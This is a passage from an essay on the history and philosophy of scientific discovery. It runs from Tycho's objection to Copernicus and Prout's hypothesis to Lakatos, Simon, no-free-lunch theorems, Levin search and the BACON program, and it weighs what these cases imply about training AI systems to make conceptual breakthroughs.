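Telescopes seemed to confirm Tycho's argument. *Regarding how Tycho Brahe noted the absurdity of the Copernican Theory* (2011) reports that Giovanni Battista Riccioli measured star widths about one-sixth as large as Tycho's. But his telescope could also have detected a parallax one-sixth as large, so the ratio between the two stayed the same. The discs he saw came from light waves spreading out as they passed through the telescope, and didn't show the stars' real size. According to *Whence Tycho's Case against Copernicus* (2023), respected astronomers still believed in these star sizes well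 into the eighteenth century. For decades, then, someone who followed the best measurements had a good reason to reject Copernicus.

Brahe also tried to test Copernicus by observing Mars. APS's *Copernicus and the Aesthetic Impulse* says the test had no chance of success because the solar system was 20 times larger than anyone supposed. Johannes Kepler later used Brahe's observations of the planets to work out their true orbits.

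Patel writes in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that a strict believer in falsification could not have rejected Brahe's system until 1838, more than a century too late. Williams (2004), in *Bradley, James*, reports that James Bradley and Samuel Molyneux began looking for parallax in 1725. Parallax would have put their star farthest south in December, but it kept moving south until March and shifted by about 40 arcseconds in all.

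Bradley realised that the Earth's motion was changing the apparent direction of incoming light, much as rain seems to slant towards someone running through it. The Earth moves at about 30 kilometres a second and light at 300,000. The ratio, 1/10,000, corresponds to a tilt of about 21 arcseconds one way, and the same the other way six months later. This was direct evidence that the Earth moves, and the Royal Society heard Bradley's account in 1729.

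In 1838 Bessel measured the distance to the star 61 Cygni as 11.4 light years, according to Carnegie Science. At that distance the parallax is about 0.3 arcseconds, roughly 200 times smaller than Brahe could have detected. Even then, a true result was hard to recognise. MacTutor's *Parallax* reports that astronomers considered Thomas Henderson's figure for Alpha Centauri unproven until his successor confirmed it in 1842. The successor also listed twenty other stars with apparent parallaxes averaging 0.3 arcseconds, and nobody has confirmed any of them.

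Patel's broader point still holds after the corrections. Most astronomers had accepted that the Earth moves before Bradley showed it, so they must have had other reasons.

### Why anyone preferred Copernicus

Copernicus's theory was no more accurate than Ptolemy's, at least in 1543. Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, calculated where the planets really were in the sixteenth century and compared this with the almanacs of the time. Almanacs based on the two theories had errors of about the same size, up to 5 degrees for Mars, or ten times the width of the full Moon. It is therefore fairer to say that Copernicus's theory was no better than to say, as Patel does, that it was less accurate.

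Copernicus's theory was also no simpler than Ptolemy's. By Gingerich's count, Copernicus needed 18 circles to describe the planets' motion along the sky, and Ptolemy needed 15. The mathematician Terence Tao told Patel in *Terence Tao*, an earlier episode of the podcast, that Copernicus's theory was much simpler. Patel gets the comparison right, but he also repeats the story that astronomers had spent centuries adding small corrective circles, called epicycles, to Ptolemy's system. Gingerich found that the leading almanac-maker before Copernicus used Ptolemy's original scheme almost unchanged.

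Copernicus did gain a connection between the planets. In Ptolemy's system, an astronomer could make one planet's orbit larger or smaller without affecting the others. In the Copernican system, the Earth's motion shows up in the apparent path of every planet, which fixes the relative sizes of all the orbits. Copernicus wrote that without this connection, the separate parts were like well-drawn limbs that don't belong to one body. He could also explain why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, which happens when the Earth overtakes them or they overtake the Earth.

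But the experts didn't always admire the parts of Copernicus's work that lasted. Ptolemy had made each planet move at a steady rate as seen from an off-centre point, the equant. Copernicus got rid of the equant so that he could use only uniform circular motion, and Brahe, the best observer of his age, praised him for exactly this (Blair 1990). Within a few decades, Kepler had abandoned uniform circular motion altogether.

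Gingerich also doubts that astronomy was in the kind of crisis Kuhn described. If he is right, Kuhn's warning signs were absent before one of the most famous revolutions in science. Historians haven't settled this, and *Was there a crisis before the Copernican revolution* re-examines Gingerich's criticisms.

### Prout's whole numbers

Patel takes another example from Lakatos. In 1815 the chemist William Prout suggested that all atoms are made of hydrogen, so every atomic weight should be a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. (Patel says "nuclei", but nobody knew of the atomic nucleus until 1911.) Many elements came close, but chlorine, at about 35.5, did not.

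On Patel's account, Prout's supporters first blamed impure samples, but no amount of purification helped. Then they suggested that the basic unit might be half a hydrogen atom. Better measurements gave 35.46, which didn't fit halves either. Nearly a century passed before scientists understood that an element can have several isotopes, atoms with different weights but almost the same chemistry. About 75.8% of chlorine atoms weigh 34.97 units and the other 24.2% weigh 36.97, so the average is

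0.758 × 34.97 + 0.242 × 36.97 ≈ 35.45

Each isotope's mass is very close to a whole number, but not exactly one, partly because binding a nucleus together releases energy and so reduces its mass. Prout was roughly right about single atoms, but chemists were weighing mixtures of isotopes, and more careful weighing only gave them a more precise average. They normally separated mixtures chemically, which couldn't work here.

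### The ether and special relativity

In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the Earth's motion through the ether by comparing light beams travelling in different directions. They found no difference. Nielsen points out that this ruled out only some theories of the ether, although textbooks often say it disproved the ether. Leading physicists went to work on the remaining theories, and Michelson was still doing ether experiments in the 1920s. In the same decade another physicist, Miller, reported detecting the ether on Mount Wilson in California, but Einstein didn't give up relativity.

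Hendrik Lorentz explained the missing difference by supposing that objects shrink as they move through the ether. In his completed theory, a moving clock also runs slow, and a process that takes a time *t*<sub>0</sub> at rest takes

*t* = *t*<sub>0</sub> / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

when it moves at speed *v*, where *c* is the speed of light. In 1905 Einstein reached the same formula without any ether. He started from two principles: the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving steadily, and so is the speed of light.

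Patel said in the interview that experiments can't tell these two theories apart. Nielsen objected, citing measurements from around 1940 of muons, short-lived particles that form high in the atmosphere. A muon at rest lasts about 2.2 millionths of a second on average. In that time, a particle moving at nearly the speed of light travels about 660 metres. According to the formula, a muon moving at 99.5% of the speed of light lasts about ten times as long, so it can travel more than 6 kilometres, and many muons do reach the ground. Nielsen thought this would have been "a massive setback" for Lorentz.

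Patel was closer to the truth on this point, though he backed down. Lorentz at first treated his altered time as a mathematical convenience, and the muons count against that interpretation. But his completed theory contains the same formula as Einstein's and predicts the same long-lived muons, so physicists chose between the two on other grounds. Einstein's version did away with an ether that no experiment could detect, an advantage physicists could appreciate at once. It also led him to a new theory of gravity, but that advantage took ten years to appear.

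Henri Poincaré came even closer to special relativity than Lorentz. By Nielsen's account, he had both of Einstein's principles, yet in 1909 he still thought that some force squeezed moving objects. Nielsen guesses that Poincaré knew too much to give up the old picture, but adds that some historians would disagree.

### Lakatos's test

The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientists should test theories severely and reject the ones that fail. But a failed prediction doesn't show which assumption to reject. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis. For example, the motion of Uranus contradicted Newton's laws combined with the belief that there were only seven planets, and astronomers could give up either one. The physicist Pierre Duhem thought that scientists just have to use their good sense to choose.

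Lakatos wanted something more definite. In the Newtonian research programme, as Lahav and Massimi explain, Newton's laws were the hard core, and the number of planets belonged to the protective belt, which supporters may adjust. Lakatos called the ban on attacking the core the negative heuristic, and supporters' ideas about how to develop the belt the positive heuristic. A programme is progressive if changes to the belt lead to new predictions that come true, and degenerating if the predictions fail or the changes only explain awkward facts after the event.

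| Proposal | Further prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A planet beyond Uranus | A planet at a particular place in the sky | Galle found it in 1846 |
| A planet inside Mercury's orbit | An object near the Sun during eclipses | Searches up to 1908 found nothing |
| An exponent of 2.00000016 | Slightly different motions for the Moon and planets | Observations disagreed |
| General relativity | The Sun bends passing starlight by 1.7 arcseconds | British expeditions confirmed it in 1919 |

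The results column makes these proposals easy to tell apart, but nobody could have filled it in beforehand. In 1859 Newton's programme had recently led to the discovery of Neptune, a highly progressive result, so Lakatos's test would have encouraged astronomers to look for Vulcan. Prout's programme seemed to be degenerating for most of a century before the discovery of isotopes vindicated much of it. Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend objected that, without a time limit, the test never gives anyone a reason to abandon a programme. But any limit short enough to be useful would have led chemists to abandon Prout's programme before isotopes were discovered.

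Patel makes the same point by imagining a determined Newtonian. When nobody can find the planet, the Newtonian concludes that it must be very small and calls for a bigger telescope. If that fails, perhaps dust is hiding the planet, and if there is no dust, perhaps a magnetic field is disturbing the instruments. Each step is reasonable, and success at any of them would have been a triumph.

Because of this objection, the test can't serve as a rule for choosing a theory, but it still has some use as a running record, which can shift the odds long before anyone knows the answer. By 1908, Newtonian explanations of Mercury's orbit had failed for almost fifty years, and a physicist could fairly conclude that a different kind of theory was a better bet than it had been in 1859.

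### What Patel and Tao infer about AI

Patel bases his doubts about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on these histories. He argues that scientists have no quick way to check whether an attempt at a large conceptual advance has succeeded. They may recognise the advance only decades later, and the tests available when it is proposed may favour the worse theory.

His examples support this to different degrees. A reward for agreeing with the best observations would have penalised Copernicus over the size of the stars, and Prout over chlorine. It would have scored Lorentz and Einstein about equally. But Mercury's motion is evidence against Patel. Einstein was already hoping to explain it in 1907, when he wrote to a friend that so far his ideas didn't seem to work. Berche and Medina's account mentions attempts based on special relativity that gave only a sixth of the missing amount,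 and a theory of Gunnar Nordström's that gave a sixth in the wrong direction. When Einstein had the right equations in 1915, he knew within days that they were right. The anomaly had been unexplained for 56 years, and any new theory in that time could have been tested against it.

An old anomaly of this kind could serve as an automatic check on a theory, provided that no one can make the theory pass just by adjusting a number, as Hall did. So how long people take to accept a theory can be a poor guide to how quickly someone could have tested it.

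Patel's conclusion is also narrower than it may sound. Even if nobody can reward a model directly for conceptual breakthroughs, it might learn skills on easier tasks that help it make them. Einstein, likewise, developed relativity without first training on a series of similar breakthroughs.

Tao raised a more basic problem than delay when he told Patel that an idea's value depends on what people later do with it, which depends partly on culture. Base ten is useful largely because everyone uses it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, became standard, but another design might have done so first. No one could grade an idea objectively by examining it alone. For this reason, Tao thought reinforcement learning may never work as well for judging whether an idea will be fruitful as it does for more local problems.

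This seems right for standards and tools, where much of the benefit comes from other people making the same choice. It is less convincing for theories about nature. Mercury's perihelion would move 43 arcseconds a century more than Newtonian gravity predicts whether or not physicists had adopted general relativity.

### Partial signs and their limits

One early sign that an idea may succeed is unity, which Nielsen admires in Newton's theory. Copernicus's theory also had it, because it linked the planets' orbits to one another. This advantage was visible in 1543, long before the theory made better predictions.

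Scientists can also see early on that two successful theories conflict. Under special relativity, no influence can travel faster than light, but in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly. Nielsen says Einstein saw the problem almost at once. Einstein then knew he needed a new theory of gravity, but he did not know what it would be, and finding it took him most of a decade.

Simplicity is harder to use than it sounds. Patel worries that a model trained to fit the planets' positions would just keep adding epicycles. *The Copernican Revolution from the Inside* explains why that would work so well: circles upon circles are an early version of Fourier analysis, a general technique for approximating functions. Nielsen's answer was to press the model for the simplest explanation. One way to do this is to choose the theory with the lowest score on

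error + *λ* × number of circles

where *λ* sets the price of each extra circle. But with roughly equal errors, Ptolemy's 15 circles beat Copernicus's 18 at any price. Copernicus would win only if the score also gave enough credit for fixing the sizes of the orbits, and somebody would have to think of including that.

Successful new predictions are better evidence, but they can mislead too. Tao's example is Johann Bode's rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun. In units of the Earth's distance, the rule is

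0.4 + 0.3 × 2<sup>*n*</sup>

with *n* going up by one for each planet from Venus, where it is 0. The rule left a gap between Mars and Jupiter. When William Herschel discovered Uranus, it fitted, at 19.2 against a predicted 19.6, and then Ceres turned up in the gap. After two successes like these, Lakatos would have had to call the rule progressive. Then came Neptune, at 30.1 instead of 38.8, and astronomers now regard the rule as a coincidence. Kepler had fitted his own third law to just six planets, and that one was right.

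Perhaps a model could learn to weigh such signs better than any formula does. Tao suggested something similar later in the same conversation, wondering whether citations and mentions at conferences show which ideas are fruitful. Researchers could train a model on thousands of old papers, rewarding it when it correctly predicts which ones later scientists built on. Because those outcomes are already known, the researchers wouldn't have to wait decades to check the predictions.

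This is the best reply to Patel. But a model that has read about isotopes can't judge Prout fairly, so it would have to learn only from texts written before their discovery. Citations also measure popularity, so they would have counted against Aristarchus. Few changes have been as large as relativity, so the model would have to train mostly on much smaller ideas. It might become very good at predicting which ordinary papers will matter and still be no better than Brahe at identifying what was valuable in Copernicus.

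## Whether a general method of discovery is possible

Nielsen's definition implies only that nobody yet has a routine method for the problems where science gets stuck. The stronger claim that no such method could exist needs a separate argument. That claim is easy to confuse with the claim that every method fails on some problem, which could be true even if every problem had a method that solves it.

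Bacon hoped for a general method of discovery. Many twentieth-century philosophers thought no such method was possible, and since the 1970s computer scientists have proved theorems that partly support each side.

### Discovery and justification

In 1840, William Whewell, the English scholar who coined the word "scientist", divided discovery into three parts. A scientist has a happy thought, uses it to bind the facts together, and tests the result. Whewell believed method could guide the binding and testing, but not the happy thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* quotes him as writing that "no maxims can be given which inevitably lead to discovery". Yet he didn't attribute the happy thought to luck. He compared the fact that prompts it to a spark that fires a gun already loaded and aimed.

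In 1938 the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach named the two sides of this division the context of discovery and the context of justification. According to *Values in Science* (Aufrecht, 2010), he wanted to separate the way theories actually develop from their rational reconstruction, a tidied version of the reasoning. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. The dream belongs to the context of discovery and has no bearing on whether benzene is a ring. Kekulé's evidence for the ring was the number of different compounds that chemists could make from benzene.

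Karl Popper argued in 1934 that the act of conceiving a theory neither needs logical analysis nor allows it. He left that act to psychologists and limited the logic of science to testing. Philosophers later used the name "discovery machine objection" for this view that no one could write down a logical procedure for producing new ideas. For several decades, most philosophers of science agreed that discovery wasn't their subject.

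But the distinction doesn't show that discovery has no method. A jeweller can test a diamond without knowing where it came from, yet mining companies still have methods for finding diamonds. Reichenbach thought that scientists' discoveries often follow the principle of induction, though he treated this as a fact of psychology. *Why Can't There Be a Logic of Discovery?* concludes that his distinction has nothing to do with whether a logic of discovery exists, and that his defence of induction implies that one does.

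In the 1950s, the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson tried to supply the missing logic by reviving Charles Peirce's idea of abduction. When a scientist finds a surprising fact that a certain kind of hypothesis would make unsurprising, the scientist has a reason to work on hypotheses of that kind. But too many hypotheses pass this test. An unseen planet, a cloud of dust and a change to the law of gravity would each have made Mercury's motion unsurprising. Abduction also applies only after someone has thought of the hypothesis, and Popper said that there was no logic for thinking of one.

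Jantzen (2016), in *Discovery without a ‘logic’ would be a miracle*, argues from scientists' success instead. Scientists regularly introduce new theoretical quantities that go on to fit further data, and they do it in very few tries. There are so many possible hypotheses that even an enormous number of guesses would almost certainly fail. So either the history of science is a miracle or scientists have at least one method for generating hypotheses. This is a good argument against pure guesswork, but it doesn't show that the same method works in every field or that anybody could write it down.

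### Tacit skill and broken rules

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, doubted that anybody could write down a general method of discovery. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a face among thousands without being able to explain how, and cyclists keep their balance without knowing the physics. In his view, picking promising problems is a similar skill, which scientists learn by working beside people who already do it well. A rulebook can't replace this training, because applying a rule takes skill, and so would applying a second rule about how to use the first.

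Polanyi's argument is a strong objection to Bacon, who expected his method to make differences in talent matter less, but a much weaker one to a machine that learns from examples. Software learns to recognise faces from labelled photographs, somewhat as Polanyi's apprentice learns from a master, without a programmer writing down the rules. Once trained, it runs through the same arithmetic for every picture, so its method is mechanical even though its makers can't put it into words. Polanyi's argument has more force where there are few examples to learn from, as with scientists like Darwin or Einstein.

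Paul Feyerabend went further in *Against Method* (1975), arguing that scientists have at some time broken every rule of method, and that science needed them to. His main example was Galileo. Galileo's opponents argued that the Earth must be still, because a stone dropped from a tower lands at its foot, and a moving Earth would leave the stone behind. Galileo kept Copernicus's theory and changed the concept of motion, so that the stone shares the Earth's movement as it falls. A rule against theories that contradict plain observation would have stopped him. The only principle Feyerabend would offer was "anything goes", and he later said he had meant it as a joke about people who insist on having a principle.

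His examples show that good rules have exceptions, but not that a scientist who ignores the rules will do as well as one who usually follows them. In chess, keeping the queen is still a good rule for beginners, even though players sometimes win by giving it up.

### Simon's reply

Herbert Simon, an economist, psychologist and pioneer of AI, was one of the first to defend discovery as a rational process. He opened *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* (1973) by pointing out that Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* denies that such a logic exists. Simon treated discovery as a search through a space of possibilities, in which heuristics help the searcher avoid most of the unpromising ones. He didn't promise that the search would always succeed. But if some heuristics find answers faster than others, people can study which are better and recommend them, and Simon thought this was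 enough to call a logic.

Simon used a safe to show how much heuristics can shorten a search. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so there are 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, and a burglar trying them blindly would need about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, which takes about 50 attempts per dial, or 500 in total. Early signs that an idea will succeed, such as unity, work like these clicks, but they can also mislead, as Bode's rule showed.

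Simon also answered a puzzle from Plato that Polanyi had revived. The puzzle is that if you know what you are looking for, you don't need to look for it, and if you don't know, you won't recognise it when you find it. Polanyi thought scientists escape the puzzle because they have a tacit sense of what is there to be found. Simon replied in 1976 that they only need a test for whether they have found it. Someone can look for an even number that isn't the sum of two primes by checking 4, 6, 8 and so on, with no idea which number it will be or whether there is one.

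In *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987) he applied the theory to his own work. About half of the different words in a book occur only once, a sixth occur twice and a twelfth occur three times. Simon noticed that these fractions fit

*f*(*i*) = 1 / (*i* (*i* + 1))

where *i* is the number of times a word occurs. He then looked for a process that would produce them, and found one by imagining an author adding one word at a time and often reusing earlier words. None of the steps seemed mysterious to him. But he may have first seen the data around 1936, and he found the explanation in 1954. He was busy with other things and didn't clearly remember how he had done it, so this is weak evidence that discovery is ordinary problem-solving.

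Simon gave better evidence in *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?* (1995). Researchers gave 14 college students the data behind Kepler's third law without telling them what the numbers represented, and four found the law. Programs such as BACON had also rediscovered it. In these cases, however, somebody had already chosen the right two columns of numbers, which was a large part of Kepler's achievement. Downes, in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*, also objects that Simon's account is too individualistic because it puts all of discovery inside one person's head.

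Simon recognised that scientists search several spaces at once, including possible experiments, instruments and ways of representing the problem. He wrote that the greatest discoveries often have to wait for a new representation or instrument. Nielsen makes a similar point. A physicist looking for a better theory of the ether in 1890 was searching a space that didn't contain Einstein's theory, so no heuristic for searching that space would have found it. Simon's answer is to search the space of representations too, but he says little about how anyone would know what that space contains.

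Majumdar (2026), in *The Existential Theory of Research*, shows mathematically how much the representation matters, for problems whose answer is a sum of simple pieces. If a signal takes *K*<sub>1</sub> pieces to describe in one language and *K*<sub>2</sub> in another, then

*K*<sub>1</sub> × *K*<sub>2</sub> ≥ 1 / *μ*²

where *μ* is the greatest overlap between a piece of one language and a piece of the other. Take a sound recording of 10,000 samples. One language describes it moment by moment and the other as a mixture of pure tones, which makes 1/*μ*² equal to 10,000. A single click is one piece in the first language and needs all 10,000 tones in the second. Someone who knew only about tones would think the click extremely complicated.

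Majumdar concludes that no research framework can guarantee simple descriptions in every language, recovery from too few observations, and fast exact answers to every problem. He proves this by combining known results, assuming for the part about speed that P and NP differ. His proof rules out a perfect method, but scientists have made discoveries without ever having one.

### No free lunch

A better-known theorem seems to rule out general methods altogether. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, start with a finite set of points to try and a finite set of possible scores. A problem *f* gives every point a score. A search algorithm *a* uses the points tried so far and their scores to choose a new point, and never tries the same one twice. After *m* trials, it has produced an ordered list of scores, *d*. Wolpert and Macready proved that for any two algorithms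 *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>,

Σ<sub>*f*</sub> P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*<sub>1</sub>) = Σ<sub>*f*</sub> P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*<sub>2</sub>)

where both sums run over all possible problems. Averaged over every problem, then, all algorithms have the same chance of producing any given list of scores. None of them beats random search.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are three experiments, A, B and C, and each either works or doesn't. That makes eight possible worlds, and in seven of them at least one experiment works. One researcher tries the experiments in the order A, B, C, and another in the order B, C, A. The table shows the total number of experiments each researcher needs to get a first success across those seven worlds.

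| Worlds | A, then B, then C | B, then C, then A |
|---|---|---|
| The five in which A never works without B | 9 | 6 |
| The two in which A works and B doesn't | 2 | 5 |
| All seven | 11 | 11 |

Averaged over all seven worlds, the two orders take the same number of experiments. In the five worlds where A never works without B, the second researcher needs 1.2 experiments on average and the first needs 1.8. In the other two worlds, the second researcher needs more experiments than the first, and the extra ones exactly equal the total she saved in the five.

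The usual objection is that nature doesn't draw problems evenly from everything possible. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) says that assuming an even draw "seems absurd" for real situations. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string of digits, helps to explain why. Short programs are scarce, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. An even draw therefore nearly always gives a world that looks like noise, with no laws to discover. Science is impossible in the great majority of the worlds that Wolpert and Macready average over.

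*Optimization of Sums of Bivariate Functions* (2025) cites a theorem that makes the objection precise. All algorithms tie on a set of problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that reassigning a problem's scores among its points always gives another problem in the set. The five worlds in the table fail this condition, since swapping the results of A and B can produce a world in which A works without B. The paper shows that the set of functions that are sums of two-variable terms fails it too. The gravitational energy of the solar system has this form, with one term for each pair of bodies.

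Wolpert and Macready anticipated part of this. They agree that real problems have structure, but argue that structure helps only if a researcher knows what it is and builds it into the search. If nobody knows whether A depends on B or B on A, there is still no reason to start with B.

One way round this is to assume only that simple worlds are likelier than complicated ones. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real learning problems share a lot of structure and that neural networks are well suited to that structure. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that, under such an assumption, some learning algorithms do better than others on average. However, its algorithms are computable only in the limit, which means a computer can get closer and closer to the right answer but can't tell when it is close enough.

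People can't prove that simple laws will keep working without circular reasoning, because their reason for expecting it is that such laws have worked before. Human scientists depend on the same assumption, so the problem isn't specific to machines. The theorem explains why a heuristic can succeed for a century and then fail when researchers reach a problem without the structure it relies on. This supports the claim that every method fails somewhere. But some other method will suit the new problem, and the theorem gives no reason to think that nobody can find it.

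### A search that finds any answer it can check

For many problems, a method that is certain to work already exists. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin described it in 1973. It needs a problem with a quick check, so that a computer can easily tell whether a proposed answer is right. It then runs every possible program side by side, gives a program of *L* bits a share of about 2<sup>−*L*</sup> of the running time, and checks whatever each program produces. If a program of *L* bits would solve the problem in *t* steps, the search finds an answer in roughly

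2<sup>*L*</sup> × *t*

steps. Nobody has to know which program it is or understand how it works. If P equals NP, Levin's search already solves every problem in NP in what computer scientists count as a reasonable time.

The factor 2<sup>*L*</sup> makes the search impractical because it doubles with every extra bit. A program of 100 bits holds about as much information as twelve typed characters, much less than most useful programs, but the factor is already about 10<sup>30</sup>. A computer that runs 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second would need about 40,000 years to find the program, even if the program took only one step to run. If it took a million steps, the search would last about three times the age of the universe.

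Blind search has still found new things when the answer was short. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram describes several examples from his own work. In 1981 he ran all 256 rules of a simple kind of cellular automaton, a row of cells that change colour step by step. One of them, rule 30, produced complicated patterns that he had never imagined. Later he searched through possible machines for the simplest universal Turing machine, a minimal computer that can run any program, and found a candidate with two states and three colours. There are about 3 million machines of that size, so specifying one takes less than 22 bits of information. He began looking in the early 1990s, but the machine wasn't proved universal until 2007, so in this case checking the answer was the hard part.

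Wolfram also thinks that no AI will ever completely solve science, because for many systems no shortcut exists and the only way to find out what they do is to run them step by step. He calls this computational irreducibility. It limits what people can predict as much as what computers can. It does little to rule out automated discovery, since scientists mostly make discoveries about the parts of nature where shortcuts exist.

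The strong claim that no mechanical method can make discoveries is therefore false wherever an answer exists and can be checked quickly. In mathematics, a computer can list every possible proof in order of length and have Lean check each one, so it will eventually prove anything provable from the chosen axioms. If a statement has no proof, the computer could run for ever without any sign that it should stop. In the laboratory, a check may take months, and nobody in 1543 could have written down a check for a theory like Copernicus's.

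People still dispute how many resources the search takes and whether anyone has a way to check the results. This reading fits fairly well with Nielsen's remark on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the bottleneck is greater when an idea is harder to have, which makes being stuck a matter of degree.

A heuristic shortens the search by giving more time to programs that are more likely to work. In the 1980s, Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic probability theory, proposed that a system should adjust how it divides its time after each problem it solves, so that it finds programs using the same ideas sooner. If experience makes a 100-bit program as easy to find as a 60-bit one, the same computer finds it in about a second instead of 40,000 years.

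### Methods for finding methods

Solomonoff's proposal raises a serious difficulty for Nielsen, who says that people study what has worked and apply it again. People can study how earlier scientists got unstuck as well as how they solved routine problems. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1925 that the greatest invention of the nineteenth century was "the invention of the method of invention". If people can learn to find new methods, perhaps machines can too.

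According to Spescha, human researchers learn from past trials which new ones are worth making, and these better trials teach them more. But he adds that "blindness begins where existing knowledge ends", because if scientists could foresee the result of a trial, they wouldn't learn anything new from it. Though this is true of any single trial, someone who can't foresee the result may still be much better than chance at choosing what to try, just as good poker players bet well without seeing their opponents' cards.

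Nielsen could answer that once people know a method for finding methods, it becomes one of the known methods, and they will get stuck where it fails. They can then look for a method for finding such methods, but they will get stuck where that one fails too. However many times they repeat this, the remaining problems will be the ones that nothing so far has solved.

The reply is logically sound but, like the selection effect, it holds no matter how few problems remain. If each new level solves half of the problems the previous levels left, fewer than one in a thousand remain after ten levels. If each level solves hardly any, researchers stay stuck and need many people trying different ideas.

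A machine also doesn't need a separate procedure for every level. Levin's search runs every program, including programs that write other programs or look for better ways to search. A learning system can likewise keep one fixed learning rule while everything it learns changes. Nielsen says a process is set in advance, which is true of such a system but not of its methods. The system still isn't guaranteed to succeed. Wolpert and Macready point out that, without further assumptions, an algorithm's past success on a problem doesn't justify expecting more success, even on the same problem.

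The other half of the objection is that a physical process has already produced general relativity, because Einstein's brain obeyed the laws of physics. A machine could in principle do whatever Einstein did, unless brains depend on physics that no computer could imitate. A few people, most famously the mathematician Roger Penrose, think they do, but there is little evidence for this.

It doesn't follow that anybody knows how to build such a machine, or that it would be quick. A human brain wasn't enough for Lorentz or Poincaré, who both kept the old picture of space and time. The process that led to relativity arguably included all the physicists who worked on the ether and failed. So the example of human scientists shows that a machine can get past a point where known methods fail, but it might also need many attempts and long delays.

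How much a machine could gain from learning therefore depends on whether the methods that resolved old difficulties also help with new ones. Nielsen thinks they don't, and the history of physics offers a good test. In 1905 Einstein gave up absolute time, partly because no observer could measure it. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg gave up electron orbits in atoms for much the same reason, which led him to the first complete form of quantum mechanics. When the physicist Philipp Frank pointed out that Einstein had introduced this approach himself, Einstein replied that a good joke shouldn't be repeated too often.

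Physicists used the heuristic again in the 1960s, when Geoffrey Chew and others tried to explain the force that holds nuclei together using only quantities that experimenters can measure when particles collide. In the 1970s most physicists abandoned this programme for a theory based on quarks, which nobody has observed in isolation. A machine that had learned from Einstein and Heisenberg might well have backed Chew, as many good physicists did. We can't estimate the heuristic's success rate from three hand-picked cases. But quantum mechanics was one of Nielsen's own examples of an idea that got science past a sticking point, and Heisenberg reached it with the help of a heuristic that had worked before.

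## Computer programs that search for scientific laws

Three episodes from the history of physics can't show how often a heuristic that worked once will work again. Computer programs can supply better evidence, because researchers can write a heuristic down exactly, run it in one field after another, and see where it stops producing anything useful. They have been doing this since the 1970s.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

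Pat Langley developed the program BACON, which looks for laws in tables of measurements, with Simon and others at Carnegie Mellon University. They named it after Francis Bacon. As Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, points out, human scientists wrote all the rules that such early programs followed. In its simplest form BACON needs only three:

- If a quantity has the same value in every row, report it as a law.
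- If two quantities rise together, divide one by the other.
- If one rises while the other falls, multiply them.

The table applies these rules to modern figures for the six planets Kepler knew. *D* is a planet's distance from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as 1, and *P* is the number of years it takes to orbit.

| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
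| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 0.998 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 0.999 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.001 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.447 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.000 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so the program divides them to get *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies it by *D* to get *D*²/*P*. *D*²/*P* rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies these two and gets *D*³/*P*², which is the same for every planet to within 0.2%. The program has reached Kepler's third law by adding three columns. Kepler published his first attempt to relate the two quantities in 1596 and found the law in 1618.

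Langley (1979), in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, reported that a later version, using the same approach, had also found forms of the ideal gas law, Coulomb's law, Ohm's law, and Galileo's laws for pendulums and constant acceleration. This version could treat a constant from one set of experiments as a measurement in the next. For example, the pressure of a gas times its volume stays constant at any one temperature. If the program records that constant for each temperature, it can find how the two are related.

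*Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* describes BACON.4, which its developers tried on the kinds of data that physicists and chemists had in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. This version could invent a property that was not in its data. For example, given the currents that several batteries drive through several wires, it assigns each wire a number that makes the pattern regular. This number measures how easily the wire conducts.

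People seem to use similar rules. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* reports that four of 14 students found Kepler's law from unlabelled numbers, that a fifth came very close, and that their heuristics resembled BACON's.

BACON therefore counts somewhat against Nielsen's view that heuristics don't carry over between fields, since a few simple ones worked for planets, gases and electric circuits. But the laws it found there all have a similar form, multiplying or dividing a few measured quantities, sometimes raised to a power. BACON's rules suit laws of that form, and the program would have made no progress on natural selection.

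### Bode's law beside Kepler's

Bode's rule for the planets' distances from the Sun fitted the same six planets before it failed at Neptune. If a program can find a pattern in six rows of data, it matters whether anything in those rows can be used to distinguish a law from a coincidence.

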